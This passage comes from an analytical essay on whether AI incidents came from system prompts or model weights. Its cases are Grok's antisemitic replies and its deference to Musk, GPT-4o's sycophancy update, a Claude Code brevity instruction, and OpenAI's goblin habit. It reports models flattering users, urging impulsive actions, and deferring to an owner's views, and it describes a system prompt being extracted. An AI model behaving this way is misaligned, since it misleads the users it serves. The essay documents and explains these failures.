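for one set of weights, θ. A large difference means that the lines mattered for this model. A model with stronger safety training might have refused under the same lines, as Llama-3-8B still did for most harmful questions when Zhao and colleagues gave it unsafe guidelines. Testing this would require running the same prompts and threads through other models. xAI's explanation did not include such a comparison, or even the rates for Grok.

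Before xAI gave its explanation, Solomon Messing of New York University argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely than a change in the prompt. Developers normally prevent hateful replies through training or filters, and Messing compared relying on a prompt for this to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. The trouble began within hours of a code update, which makes a sudden change in training less likely. But Messing's broader point still holds, because weak safety training could explain why three lines had such an extreme effect.

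Little is public about that training. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI had told the people who rate Grok's responses to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Musk had also asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, though Snoswell notes that outsiders don't know whether xAI used them. There is good evidence that the old instructions triggered the failure, but how much the weights contributed is unclear.

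Another problem, in Grok 4, released on 9 July, more likely came from the weights. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it consulted a range of sources instead. The system prompt that Willison extracted didn't mention Musk's views, but it did describe the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison guessed that Grok identified xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for Musk's opinion. xAI later gave much the same explanation.

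On 13 July, xAI promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later it announced a change to the prompt, which now required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". xAI also had to deal with a side effect of the earlier failure, because Grok searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison's *xAI* quotes the instruction xAI added to fix this, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity.

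### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

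A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old reward scores an honest reply 1.0 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the scores 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.2 points after any two of the changes, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 after all three. Testing the changes one at a time would therefore not reveal the problem.

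OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured flattery, although the company's Model Spec discourages it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and launched the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

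Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. Willison (2025) published leaked versions from before and after in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be honest and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, although an employee had at first blamed the system message. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

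The new wording could offset the model's tendency to flatter but could not remove it from the weights. On Monday, OpenAI began rolling the model back to its previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback is good evidence that the failure came from the weights, but it doesn't show which training changes mattered because it reversed them all at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The old phrase may also have made the new model's flattery worse, though it had caused no such trouble before.

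### Two cleaner cases from 2026

A later case offers better evidence about a single layer. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After users complained about declining quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a 3% drop on one test, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, to this instruction.

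With many tests, one drop of 3% could be chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic also reports that the API was not affected, which counts against a fault in the weights. The complaints had other causes, including a lower default for how long the model reasoned and a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning. Because each change affected a different share of the traffic at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, although InfoQ (2026) cites a Reddit user who reported that it was still in the prompt after the announcement.

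OpenAI traced a stranger habit to its models' weights. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), responses written under an optional "Nerdy" personality prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A Nerdy response was therefore almost 80 times as likely as other responses to mention one. OpenAI found that a training reward for the personality had favoured such words, though the prompt itself had seemed to be the cause. As training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned them even more often.

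### Onset, detection and repair

| | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer the company blamed | System prompt | Weights |
| Onset | Within hours of a code change | During a two-day rollout or soon after |
| Detection | The next morning | After two days of monitoring |
| Time in use | 16 hours | About five days |
| Repair | Old lines removed; public account off for over three days | Prompt changed on Sunday; old model restored in about 24 hours |
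| Outside inspection | Published prompts, without the old lines | Leaked prompts; no access to the reward signals |

Grok's public account stayed off for longer than OpenAI needed to replace an entire model, even though deleting a few lines takes minutes. xAI had to work out which lines were responsible, and it also rebuilt the surrounding code. OpenAI could restore an earlier version without knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

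Detection probably depended more on how visible the failure was than on which layer caused it. Anyone could recognise praise for Hitler, while many users liked being flattered. The instruction in Claude Code was as easy to change as any of Grok's, but its effect was so small that weeks of tests missed it.

### What a published prompt reveals

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of eight leading AI companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their main models. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of some tools. The EU's code of practice for AI companies goes further by asking signatories to supply both the system prompt and the principles a model should follow.

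Because xAI had published its prompts, the Times could test old versions of Grok. In February, before the prompts were public, users found the instruction about Musk and Trump by asking Grok to share its "thought process", according to Czopek. But a published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending the politically correct was missing from xAI's published history. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison argued that it should update automatically whenever a prompt changes.

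Even a complete system prompt covers only one layer and omits the weights, the rewards that shaped them and the documents a model retrieved for a particular answer. GPT-4o's prompt misled readers about the cause of that model's failure, and Grok 4's gave no sign that the model would look up Musk's opinions.

A prompt can still give a clue to what is in the weights. OpenAI found the source of the goblins too late to keep them out of GPT-5.5's training, so it added an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool. Outsiders noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it. In a post that appears in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI confirmed this the next day.
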